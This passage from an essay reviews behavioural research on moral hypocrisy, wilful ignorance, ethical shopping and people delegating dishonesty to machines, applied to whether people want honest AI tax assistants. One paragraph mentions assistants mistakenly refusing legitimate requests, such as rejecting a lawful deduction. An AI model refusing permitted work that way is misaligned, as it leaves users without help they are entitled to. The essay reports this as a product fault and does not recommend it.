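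Taking the good task may also not have been wrong. *Hypocrites or maligned cooperative participants?* (2010) argues that Batson's group made contradictory demands. The instructions invited participants to suit themselves in private, then asked them to outwardly endorse the experimenter's idea of exceptional virtue. When the researchers removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

Sie makes a related argument with an example. Two people kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet within reach. Tossing a coin for it seems natural. But if one of them arrives first and sees it alone, offering a coin toss would be generous but not a duty. Batson's participants, whom the experimenters had put in charge, may have felt more like the early arrival. When asked for the "most moral" choice, they may have named the most admirable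 one. Sie cites research in which people predicted their own behaviour better after answering both what they would do in an ideal world and what they would really do.

A respondent in the car surveys who thinks that dying for ten strangers is admirable but optional can approve of the self-sacrificing car and buy a different one without hypocrisy. This defence is much weaker for a false tax return, since few people think honest reporting is optional.

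In a review of Batson's book *What's Wrong With Morality?*, Furlane adds that students may not have seen a raffle ticket as a moral matter. Furlane also says that in most of the studies at least 10 per cent of participants, and sometimes over 30 per cent, kept to their principles anyway.

### Choosing not to know

Batson's cheats had to ignore a coin lying in front of them, but participants in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007) could be selfish without that effort. One participant chose between option A, which paid the chooser $6, and option B, which paid the chooser $5. The choice also determined another participant's payment. In the baseline version, everyone could see that A paid the other person $1 and B paid them $5. In the hidden-information version, choosers saw only their own payments. The other person's payments were either the same as in the baseline or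 swapped, and choosers could find out which by clicking a button, for free.

| | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other |

*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that at baseline, 26 per cent took the $6 and 74 per cent chose the fair split. With hidden information, 63 per cent took the $6, and 44 per cent never clicked the button to reveal it. If people simply cared about the other person, anyone willing to give up a dollar to be fair should have wanted to know whether the dollar would help, especially since finding out was free. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people had been fair at baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair,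 either to themselves or to others. They called the room for excuses *moral wiggle room*.

The taxpayer from the first section, who prefers an assistant that asks no questions, can also appear moral while avoiding the cost of acting morally. Someone who gives a machine only a vague goal might be able to do the same.

Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment, so a wish to impress the experimenter is unlikely to explain it. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The effect is well established, but it is less than half the 37-point drop in the original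 experiment.

The size of the effect also depends on the details of the study. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, reviewed 14 studies that used the original game and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose actively, and least common when the game revealed the payments unless people opted out. Other researchers found no effect among Norwegian participants or in some games about donations and trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) also reports no effect, and notes that people have less need for an excuse where taking a bribe does not break a strong social norm.

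Excuses may not be the main reason people stay ignorant either. Someone who ignores the button out of boredom will still take the $6, because if the two possibilities are equally likely, the other person can expect $3 from either option, and the only certain difference is the chooser's extra dollar. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) tries to separate the motives by having the same people make several decisions online over ten days. Some decisions divided money between the participant and a charity, and others divided it between two charities, so that the participant had nothing to gain. About 23 per cent stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, and 20 per cent did when it wasn't. Even when looking would have shown that one option was plainly better for the charities, 13 per cent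 did not look.

Tho Pesch and colleagues had each person make choices with and without hidden information, so they could sort people into types. When participants' own money was involved, 61 per cent were generous in both conditions, 19 per cent were selfish in both, and 17 per cent were generous when they could see the consequences but selfish when they could avoid seeing them. The researchers attributed only about 21 per cent of the ignorance in these decisions to people who ignored the charity's payment solely when their own money was at stake and whose choices then became selfish. They attributed much of the rest to inattention or a dislike of difficult trade-offs.

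These proportions are approximate because less generous people dropped out of the experiment more often, and those who stayed became more willing to look as it went on. But the reasons matter for the design of an AI assistant. If a user overlooks a doubtful deduction because they aren't paying attention, a clear warning may be enough. A user who wants an excuse will probably find the warning irritating and look for an assistant without one.

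### Cheating a little

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that most people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. They called this *self-concept maintenance*. If they are right, a person can tell a small lie without needing an excuse, but a large one would force them to change their opinion of themselves.

May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, summarises an experiment behind this idea. Participants solved mathematical problems for money, and some of them could safely lie about their scores. Those who couldn't cheat solved an average of four problems out of 20, while those who could claimed an average of six. The difference came from many people each adding a little, not from a few bold liars. Substantially raising the payment for each problem did not change the general pattern. A selfish person with no fear of getting caught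 would have claimed all 20, with more reason to do so as the payment rose.

The evidence that moral reminders prevent cheating is weaker. *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating* describes the best-known experiment, in which half of 450 participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments and the other half ten books they had read in high school. Moderate cheating was widespread in the book group and absent in the commandments group. When Bruno Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment across many laboratories in 2018, recalling the commandments did not reduce cheating.

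*Music As a Sacred Cue?* reports a related test in Mauritius, the Czech Republic and the United States. Religious music had no overall effect on cheating, although more religious participants cheated less when they heard it. Moral reminders can also backfire. In *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, scientists who wrote about their own ethical commitments were no less willing to use questionable practices than a comparison group, and became more willing to rationalise them.

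These failures concern the reminders and do not show that people cheat as much as they can, so the pattern of small, widespread cheating may still hold. The explanation for that pattern is less secure. *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* (2025) points out that few researchers have measured how moral people think they are, and even fewer have tested experimentally whether changing that self-image affects cheating. Most have inferred it from people's earlier behavior.

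If the theory is right, users may be content with an assistant that slightly misstates a tax return in their favour but uncomfortable with one that invents a dependent child.

### Judging oneself and one's own group

*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) tested whether 61 people judged others more strictly than themselves. Participants first decided whether to earn extra money by letting an anonymous person receive more electric shocks. At least a week later, they rated how much blame someone else deserved for taking the profitable option in the same situations. Participants commonly blamed others for choices they had been willing to make themselves, though the extent varied considerably from person to person.

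In 2007, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people extend this leniency to their own group, forgiving a wrong more readily when a fellow member commits it. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, could not reproduce the finding. They tested 610 Americans in arbitrary groups created for the experiment, then 606 Democrats and Republicans. People still showed some favouritism towards their own side in the arbitrary groups and some hostility towards the other side in the political ones.

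This makes it less safe to assume that people will excuse a machine's misconduct because it serves their own party or community. It does not weaken the findings about coins and hidden payments, because those experiments measured how people acted when they stood to gain, not how they judged members of a group.

People may use moral wiggle room even when they don't feel emotionally distant from the person it harms. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) found that hiding the other person's payment raised the share of selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when that person supported the opposing party, and by about 32 points when that person supported the chooser's own party.

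### Principles that give way

Batson's results have a kinder interpretation. People may sincerely intend to be fair but give up when they face the sacrifice it requires. Batson and Thompson (2001), in *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, called this *overpowered integrity*. A hypocrite and a person with overpowered integrity may end up doing the same thing, so we can't tell them apart by their final choices, but we might by what they do before they know the outcome.

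To find out, Batson's group also gave participants the option of letting the experimenter flip the coin, as Sie describes. A hypocrite should prefer to flip it privately, to look fair while still being able to ignore the result, whereas someone who means to be fair loses nothing by letting the experimenter do it. Of the participants who chose to use the coin, 80 per cent let the experimenter flip it. But when poor performance on the dull task would bring mild electric shocks, the figure fell to 25 per cent, and half of all participants gave themselves the good task without using the coin.

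The 80 per cent gave up their opportunity to cheat while they still had an even chance of losing, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to appear moral to themselves. But they may have wanted to appear moral to the experimenter, who would know that they had handed over the coin. A cleaner test would let participants commit to a machine's random draw without anyone learning of their decision.

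Batson and Thompson concluded that both motives exist. They judged the second harshly, arguing that people who set morality aside whenever it requires a sacrifice might as well have no real principles. Batson's later summary, *Moral masquerades* (2008), reported little evidence of moral integrity and considerable evidence of hypocrisy.

May thinks this is too cynical. In the original experiments, participants believed that nobody would know how they had made their choice, so they had nobody else to deceive. If they cared only about the raffle ticket, they could have left the coin in its wrapper. May argues that people justify themselves in private only if they already care about being moral, and that guilt makes little sense without this concern. On this view, wanting to appear moral to oneself is a corrupted form of moral integrity. May accepts that self-interest also motivates people.

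The disagreement is partly about what to call a person who wants to be good and also wants the ticket. But the two accounts make different predictions about people who can commit in advance. People whose principles are sincere but fragile should welcome an assistant that reports their income correctly before they have seen what honesty will cost, much as they handed over the coin. Hypocrites should prefer an assistant that lets them adjust the figures, or one that adjusts the figures without their seeing it and can be blamed. The experiment with shocks suggests that the assistant that reports income correctly would lose customers as the tax bill grew.

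## What ethical shopping shows about demand for ethical AI

Shops have marketed products as ethical for much longer than anyone has sold AI assistants, and their customers spend their own money. Researchers have repeatedly found that people claim to care more about ethics than their shopping suggests. This difference between people's reported ethical concerns and their behaviour is called the *attitude-behaviour gap*.

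The crudest way to measure the gap between what shoppers say and what they buy is to compare a poll with total sales. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) cites a 1999 American survey in which 76 per cent of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment certified as not coming from a sweatshop. Yet in 2011 Americans spent less than $5 per person on Fair Trade goods, whose certification guarantees farmers in poor countries a minimum price. These figures cover different people and different products, so they are little evidence of whether anyone failed to do what they said they would.

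### The same households in a survey and at the till

Schäufele and Janssen (2021), in *How and Why Does the Attitude-Behavior Gap Differ Between Product Categories*, compared the same people's questionnaire answers with their purchases. Throughout 2016, 8,400 German households scanned the food they bought, and also filled in a questionnaire. About 24 per cent agreed that they were willing to pay higher prices for organic food, but only 4 per cent spent a fifth or more of their food budget on it. About 44 per cent spent less than 1 per cent of their food budget on it.

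The contrast between 24 and 4 exaggerates the gap between what people say and what they buy. Someone who pays extra for organic eggs and buys everything else as cheaply as possible is doing what they said they would, but spends far less than a fifth of their budget on organic food. Only 7 per cent fully agreed that they would pay more, and the rest of the 24 per cent chose the milder "rather agree". Attitudes to organic food also predicted purchases better than income, education or concern about price did.

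Schäufele-Elbers and Janssen (2023), in *Consumer segmentation based on three dimensions of sustainable food consumption*, sorted the same households by what they bought. The keenest 2 per cent spent about half their food budget on organic products, and 92 per cent of them said they preferred organic food. In the large mainstream group, which spent about 2 per cent of its budget on organic products, 19 per cent said the same. Given these answers and the size of each group, roughly three in ten of those who said they preferred organic food belonged to the tenth of households that bought a lot of it. Asking people about their ethics therefore helps identify the real buyers but greatly overstates their number.

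Part of the problem is *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies of ordinary products and found that people overstated the price they would pay by 21 per cent on average. That overstatement applies to the whole price, not only to the ethical premium. If the people who said they would pay $25 for a certified garment overstated by that much, they would have paid about $20.70, and most of the $5 ethical premium would disappear.

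The bias was larger for specialty goods, which take more effort to choose, but no larger for innovative products than for familiar ones. So the novelty of AI alone is no reason to distrust what people say they would pay for it. Earlier reviews that included public goods found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two or three. An ethical product is partly a public good, since much of the benefit the buyer pays for goes to other people.

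### A Fair Trade label in 26 shops

Hainmueller and colleagues changed the labels and prices in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009 instead of using a survey. They chose the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which shoppers scooped from bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, while the others used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels. Sales of the two coffees were about 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. The price was the same with either label, so this shows that some shoppers cared about how farmers were treated, at least when it cost them nothing extra.

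In a second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label in every store, but half the stores at a time charged a dollar more per pound and linked the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by about 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee at $10.99, which was not Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, with an estimated increase of 2 per cent.

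That 2 per cent is imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of about 13 per cent to a rise of about 18 per cent. But past sales suggested that an unexplained price increase of this size would normally cut sales by about a third, so even a 13 per cent fall would imply that many customers accepted the higher price for ethical reasons. The comparison is imperfect because the past sales data came from temporary discounts, when customers may have stocked up.

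Demand appeared stronger in an upmarket New York store in 2005, where Hiscox and Smyth labelled towels and candles as made under fair labour conditions for *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?* Sales rose by about 10 per cent at the usual price, and by 16 to 33 per cent when the store also raised prices by 10 to 20 per cent. Sales may have risen more at the higher prices because some shoppers took price as a sign of quality. The store was also known for supporting social causes. Hainmueller and colleagues, including Hiscox, later criticised the design for not separating the effect of the label from other differences between products and weeks.

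Hiscox and Smyth also describe an experiment in a Michigan department store that sold two groups of identical socks, one labelled as made under good working conditions. At equal prices, 43 per cent of customers bought the labelled socks, and about 25 per cent did when the labelled socks cost more. This suggests that ethical demand is real, but that it comes from a minority of shoppers and shrinks when ethical goods cost more.

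### Why people vote to ban the eggs they buy

People who don't buy what they praise may have given a *socially desirable answer*, one meant to win approval. Of the possible causes of the gap between what people say and what they buy, this one most clearly implies insincerity. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) describes research by Lai and Yue that suggests such answers matter more for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs than for organic ones. In shops, people paid as much extra for organic eggs as they had offered in experiments, but significantly less extra than they had offered for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs. One possible explanation is that people buy organic eggs partly for their own health and so have less need to exaggerate their concern for others.

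The other common causes are compatible with sincerity. A shopper on a tight budget may care about hens but care more about the rent, though one who promised to pay a particular premium and then refused has at least misjudged themselves. Others don't know which eggs come from caged hens, or buy their usual box out of habit. For *Good Attitudes Are Not Good Enough*, Meyer and Simons (2021) spent nine months accompanying six families as they shopped and ate. The families' concern for sustainability influenced their choices, but the practicalities of running a household often got in the way.

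People may also doubt that one purchase matters. In 2018, 61 per cent of California voters backed a ban on eggs from caged hens, although only 14 per cent of the eggs Californians bought were cage-free. Vukina and colleagues show with a simple model that a consistent person could do both. Let λ be the amount someone would pay to prevent the production of one box of caged eggs, d the extra price of a cage-free box, and N the number of other people who buy caged eggs. That person will

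buy cage-free eggs if λ > d, but vote for a ban if λ(N + 1) > d.

Suppose a box of cage-free eggs costs $2 more than a box of caged eggs, 10,000 other people each buy a caged box, and a voter values preventing each of those purchases at one cent. If the voter buys cage-free eggs, they pay $2 extra to prevent one purchase. A ban would also cost them $2, but it would prevent 10,001 purchases, which they value at about $100. They should therefore buy caged eggs and vote to ban them. The same reasoning could lead a taxpayer with a compliant AI assistant to vote for a rule requiring assistants to be honest.

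One experiment counts against the model. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had people buy snacks with real money and then vote on whether to ban snacks made with caged eggs in their group. About 80 per cent of those who had just chosen a caged-egg snack voted for the ban. Even when people had clear information about the eggs, support for the ban exceeded the market share of cage-free snacks by 15 to 20 percentage points, according to Lusk's account of the same experiment, *Why don't we vote like we shop?* If people voted for the ban because it achieved more than a single purchase, the gap should have been wider in groups of about 50 than in groups of about five, but it was wider in the small groups.

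Lusk is left with the possibility that people have more public-minded preferences when they vote than when they shop. That would be inconsistent, but not necessarily insincere. Unlike most respondents in the car surveys, these voters supported a rule that would bind themselves, though giving up a cheap cookie is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up one's life. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22 and 43 per cent of the people who had bought a cookie bought nothing once the ban left only the more expensive ones. Critics of a law on utilitarian cars feared the same problem on a much larger scale, but the cookie experiment involved real money.

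### Leaving ChatGPT over a military contract

Direct evidence that people choose AI products on ethical grounds is limited. The clearest episode began on 27 February 2026. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. Some social media users called on people to drop ChatGPT in protest.

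Those calls show the reason some people gave. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports what people did, using figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On the Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions also grew by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday, so some people took action as well as complaining.

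But a 295 per cent rise can involve very few people. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes an app each day, the rise would bring that to about four in 10,000. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and a further 5 per cent on the Sunday, which left them only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if a small fraction of its users switched, Claude's figures could rise sharply with little effect on ChatGPT's.

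Claude's growth lasted longer than the protest. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that Claude's paying customers had increased by 75 per cent since January, based on card payments by 28 million American consumers. How much of this was due to ethics is hard to know. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, mostly before Anthropic lost the contract, although the dispute was already in the news. It also credits new products and viral marketing. The card data leave out free users and business customers, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*.

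Practical reasons also matter. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT users rated its interface and how well it fitted into their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers.

Even people who switched entirely on principle may have given up very little, because they exchanged one capable assistant for another, much as the grocery shoppers chose the labelled coffee when it cost the same. They were also objecting to what a company had agreed to do for the military. We can't tell from their choice whether they would keep an assistant that refused to do something profitable for them.

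### When the product refuses its buyer

The buyer of Fair Trade coffee pays a small, known premium on every bag. An ethical AI may cost no more than its rivals and do everything its owner asks for months, until the owner wants something it won't do. If q is the chance that this happens in a given year and g is what the owner would have gained, the owner's expected annual loss is qg. A taxpayer with a one in ten chance each year of being tempted to evade $600 in tax would lose an expected $60 a year, but wouldn't notice this loss when subscribing.

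Sales of ethical assistants could therefore look stronger than sales of ethical coffee but be weaker evidence of what buyers want. Someone could sincerely choose a scrupulous assistant in January, then use a less scrupulous one for an hour in April to prepare a tax return. The subscription would count as a revealed preference for ethical AI, even though the April choice is the one that matters to the tax authority.

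Customers may also leave an ethical assistant for reasons other than wanting to cheat. Shoppers can't tell from a product whether the farmer received a fair price, so Fair Trade depends on a certifier they trust. AI users have a similar difficulty because they see the assistant's refusals but usually not the people it protects. Some of those refusals will be mistaken, as when an assistant rejects a lawful deduction. A user who cancels over such a mistake is impatient with a faulty product and may still care about honesty.

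The most important difference between ethical shopping and ethical AI is that the good an AI does depends on who buys it. A box of cage-free eggs replaces a box of caged ones whoever buys it, so a 14 per cent market share does roughly 14 per cent of the good that a ban would do. An honest tax assistant prevents evasion only if its owner would otherwise have evaded tax. Suppose 90 of 100 taxpayers would never hide income, so they lose nothing by choosing the honest assistant and do so, while the ten who would hide it choose a compliant one. The honest assistant would have 90 per cent of the market and would have prevented no false returns.

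## How the way of instructing a machine changes requests to cheat

The way people instruct a machine strongly affects how many of them ask it to cheat. In experiments Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2025, about 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported results for money themselves. Only about 15 per cent were honest when a machine reported for them and they instructed it by setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

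### A die worth up to six cents

Most of this evidence comes from the *die-roll task*, which behavioural scientists have used in hundreds of studies of dishonesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the result, and earns one cent for each point reported, whatever the die showed. Over ten rolls, an honest person can expect to earn about 35 cents and a person who reports only sixes earns 60, so the most anyone can expect to gain by lying is about 25 cents.

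When participants roll a real die in private, researchers can't tell who lied, only that a group's reports are too high for everyone to have been honest. Köbis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten rolls on a computer screen, which added up to 35, so they could tell who had cheated and by how much. People tend to be more honest in this version, perhaps because they suspect that the researchers can see the rolls too. The 95 per cent may therefore be higher than it would have been with a real die.

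Although only a few cents are at stake, behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. But those findings are about people who report their own rolls, so they don't show that someone who turns a dial towards profit would also dodge fares.

### Rules, training data and a dial

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four ways of reporting. One group reported their own rolls. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program and differed only in how they instructed it.

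The first group used a *rule-based interface*, in which people state what the machine must do in each possible case. They entered the number the program should report for each face of the die. Anyone who wanted to cheat had to request it explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one.

Another group chose one of three sets of examples for training the program. In one set the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the third they were always six. Each set contained ten rolls but only five reports, to recreate some of the uncertainty of real delegation, where programmers rarely read all of their training data. When the researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set would do, the most common answers were correct.

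The last group used a *goal-setting interface*, in which people choose a goal but not the steps for reaching it. They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Nothing on the dial showed how the program would make the profit. The program altered individual reports at random until they added up to a target, which ranged from 35 to 60 depending on the setting.

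The table gives the researchers' criteria for honesty and cheating, with the approximate share of people who were honest.

| Way of reporting | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reports | Every report matches the roll | Reports add up to more than the rolls, but are not all sixes | Every report is a six | 95% |
| Rules | Every rule matches the roll | Rules inflate the total, but do not always require a six | Every rule requires a six | 75% |
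| Training data | Examples that match the rolls | Examples that are sometimes too high | Examples that are always six | 50% |
| Dial | "Maximize accuracy" | Any of the five settings in between | "Maximize profit" | 15% |

Of the people who chose training data or set the dial, 68 per cent cheated at least a little, compared with 15 per cent of those who wrote rules or reported their own rolls. The researchers had predicted this difference, but not that people who wrote explicit rules would cheat more than people who reported for themselves.

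The categories make the dial look somewhat worse than it is. Only one of its seven settings counts as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, about 14 per cent would have counted as honest, which is close to the actual figure. A person who moved the dial one notch away from accuracy to gain a few cents counted as a cheat.

But carelessness can't explain how many people used the dial to cheat as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is at least 28 per cent of everyone who used it, twice what random choices would produce. Köbis and colleagues also found the same main results when they compared the numbers people reported or requested, without sorting anyone into categories.

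In Study 2, with 801 people, delegation was voluntary. Participants with access to one of the three interfaces could use it or report their own rolls. Among those who delegated, the share who were honest with each interface was almost the same as in Study 1. This comparison is less rigorous because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't, but it shows that the first result didn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

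The researchers expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more users, but about half the participants delegated whichever interface they had. People who had set out to cheat without feeling dishonest should have been especially keen to use the dial. The cheating therefore seems to have come less from people seeking out a machine to lie for them than from people who already had one in front of them and found it easy to ask it to lie.

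If the people who declined to use the dial were as honest as those who had no machine, about 45 per cent of everyone offered a dial would cheat. That combines 85 per cent of the half who used it with 5 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be much lower than the 85 per cent among dial users, but still nine times the rate among people with no machine.

### How vagueness could lower the moral cost

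Köbis and colleagues explain the difference between interfaces by how bad each one makes people feel about cheating. Someone who writes a rule that turns ones into sixes has spelled out the lie, and probably feels much as they would if they told it themselves. Setting a dial to profit only requires asking for a good result, so it gives people *plausible deniability*, meaning that they can believably deny, to others or to themselves, that they wanted a lie.

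In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the two lead researchers, compares this to the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while looking the other way. The behavioural economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, similarly says in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that nudging someone else towards a lie may damage a person's self-image less than telling it outright.

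A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a participant would find lying outright as unpleasant as losing 80 cents. Cheating fully would earn them only 25 cents, so they report honestly. If asking for the same lie through a dial feels only a quarter as bad, it is as unpleasant as losing 20 cents, which is 5 cents less than they would gain. They now cheat, although they are no greedier and disapprove of lying as much as before.

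In general, let g be the gain from cheating, c the moral cost of lying outright, and s the share of that cost that a person still feels when they use a particular interface. The person cheats if

g > sc.

Now suppose that people's moral costs are spread evenly between 0 and 500 cents. With 25 cents to gain, the share of people who cheat is

25 / (500s) = 0.05 / s, as long as s is at least 0.05.

If people feel the full cost (s = 1), 5 per cent cheat, as in the group that reported their own rolls. To match the other groups, s would have to be 0.2 for the rules, 0.1 for the training data and about 0.06 for the dial. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how moral costs are distributed. But on these assumptions the rules remove four-fifths of the cost of lying even though they are perfectly explicit, so vagueness can't be the reason.

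Rahwan suggests that acting through a machine itself creates a buffer, since shoplifting feels different from sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item. The methods also differ in how many lies they require. Eight of the ten rolls were below six, so a person reporting for themselves had to look at the screen and enter a false number eight times to collect the full 25 cents, or about 3 cents a lie. A person who wrote rules could get the same result with five false rules, and a person with the dial needed to set it only once. Having fewer lies to tell might make cheating easier even if each lie were equally explicit. In some other games, however, people who program a machine in advance behave more fairly, so acting through a machine does not always make people more selfish.

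There is little direct evidence that people felt less moral discomfort. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other feelings in all four main studies and found no clear pattern. Such questions may be a poor test, because someone who has excused their own behavior will report little guilt, and so will someone who never thought they had done anything wrong.

### Whether asking for profit is asking for a lie

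Participants may have had good reason to think they were doing nothing wrong. "Maximize profit" is not plainly a request to lie, and a business that tells its accountant to maximise profit normally means within the law. The researchers also put that setting on the dial themselves, in a study that people had joined to earn money, so perhaps most of the 85 per cent simply used an option they thought they were being encouraged to use.

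Köbis and colleagues got similar results with different labels, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". This rules out a quirk of the original wording as the explanation, but the objection remains because neither new label mentions dishonesty.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test, an experiment with 788 people. Everyone had to use the dial and could earn a bonus of between 35 and 60 pence. The ends of the dial had the original labels for some participants and "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for the others.

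| | Accuracy to profit | Honesty to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fully honest setting | 11% | 30% |
| Chose the full cheating setting | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus | 51p | 46p |

The objection is therefore partly right, since some people who would ask for profit won't explicitly ask for cheating. An honest report earned 35 pence, and the blunter labels reduced the average dishonest gain above that from 16 pence to 11, or by about a third.

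But 70 per cent of people still chose something other than full honesty when the other end of the dial read "maximize cheating". One in five chose that extreme, and they are unlikely to have misunderstood it. Another fifth chose the exact midpoint, the same share as with the original labels. Some participants explained that they wanted a larger bonus without straying too far from accuracy, much as the theory of self-concept maintenance predicts.

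The labels may also have affected people in other ways. The word "cheating" could have made participants think the researchers were watching for it. But offering a setting called "maximize cheating" arguably made cheating a legitimate move in the game. The experiment had no group that reported its own rolls, so it can't show how much of the difference between 95 and 15 per cent comes from the labels.

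Engelmann and colleagues also tested whether people cheat because they don't know exactly what the machine will do. Half the participants could preview each setting in a table of ten sample rolls, with the number that the program would report for each one. They looked at an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 in the group without previews, and they predicted the program's reports more accurately. But they cheated about as much. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (full cheating), their average setting was 4.3, compared with 4.1 for people without previews, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

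This result fits poorly with the idea that vague instructions encourage cheating by hiding the consequences. In the experiments on moral wiggle room, people became much less selfish when they could see what their choice would do to someone else. Here, participants could see the false reports laid out in a row and kept asking for them. This may be because the die-roll task has no obvious victim. In the wiggle-room experiments the hidden payments belonged to another participant, while inflated die rolls cost only the researchers.

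In contrast, the labels changed how people saw their own conduct. With the profit label, participants rated choosing a high setting as more permissible and felt they had been more honest, although they had cheated more. They reported little guilt with either set of labels. They may sincerely have seen nothing wrong with asking for profit, or the word "profit" may have helped them avoid thinking about what was wrong with it.

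One result is ambiguous evidence of self-deception. After choosing a setting, participants predicted what the program would report, with a bonus for the most accurate. Those who had chosen full honesty predicted correctly. The others underestimated their profits, by more the further they had turned the dial towards cheating. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been justifying their choice to themselves. But no report can exceed six, so any mistake about a program that always reports sixes has to be an underestimate. A better test would ask people to predict what the program would report at settings they had not chosen.

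With the original labels, the experiment also partly repeated the goal-setting result, and 11 per cent of people chose full honesty, compared with 15 per cent before. This isn't independent confirmation, because two researchers, Raluca Rilla and Iyad Rahwan, worked on both studies, and both studies recruited people through the same online platform.

### Asking in ordinary words

People usually instruct an AI model by typing what they want. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people report ten die rolls themselves, write instructions for a human agent, and write instructions for an AI chatbot, in random order. One of these tasks, picked at random, determined their bonus. Participants then stated what they had wanted each agent to report for each roll, and the researchers used these answers to classify the instructions.

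By this measure, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with written rules and far less than with the dial. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

The low figure is surprising because people can be as vague as they like in ordinary language, so written instructions should have produced much more cheating if vagueness were enough to encourage it. Some participants did take advantage of the vagueness. Scientific American quotes one who told the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Another, in the later tax experiment, was blunter: "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

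Hints like the first one are hard to count. GPT-4, which was not told who the die-roll instructions were for, classified 26 per cent of them as dishonest, while human raters classified 40 per cent as dishonest. The difference was mostly that the raters found more requests for partial cheating. They may have recognised hints that the writers later preferred not to admit, or they may have read too much into clumsy sentences.

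The dial may have led to more cheating because it offered profit as a ready-made option. In an empty text box, a person who wants extra money has to put the request into words, even if only as a hint. The study's design may also have reduced cheating, because the same people reported their own rolls and instructed both agents in one session, and someone who had just reported honestly may have wanted to stay consistent. People may also have given the chatbot much the same instruction as the human because they had just written it, which would hide a difference in how people instruct the two.

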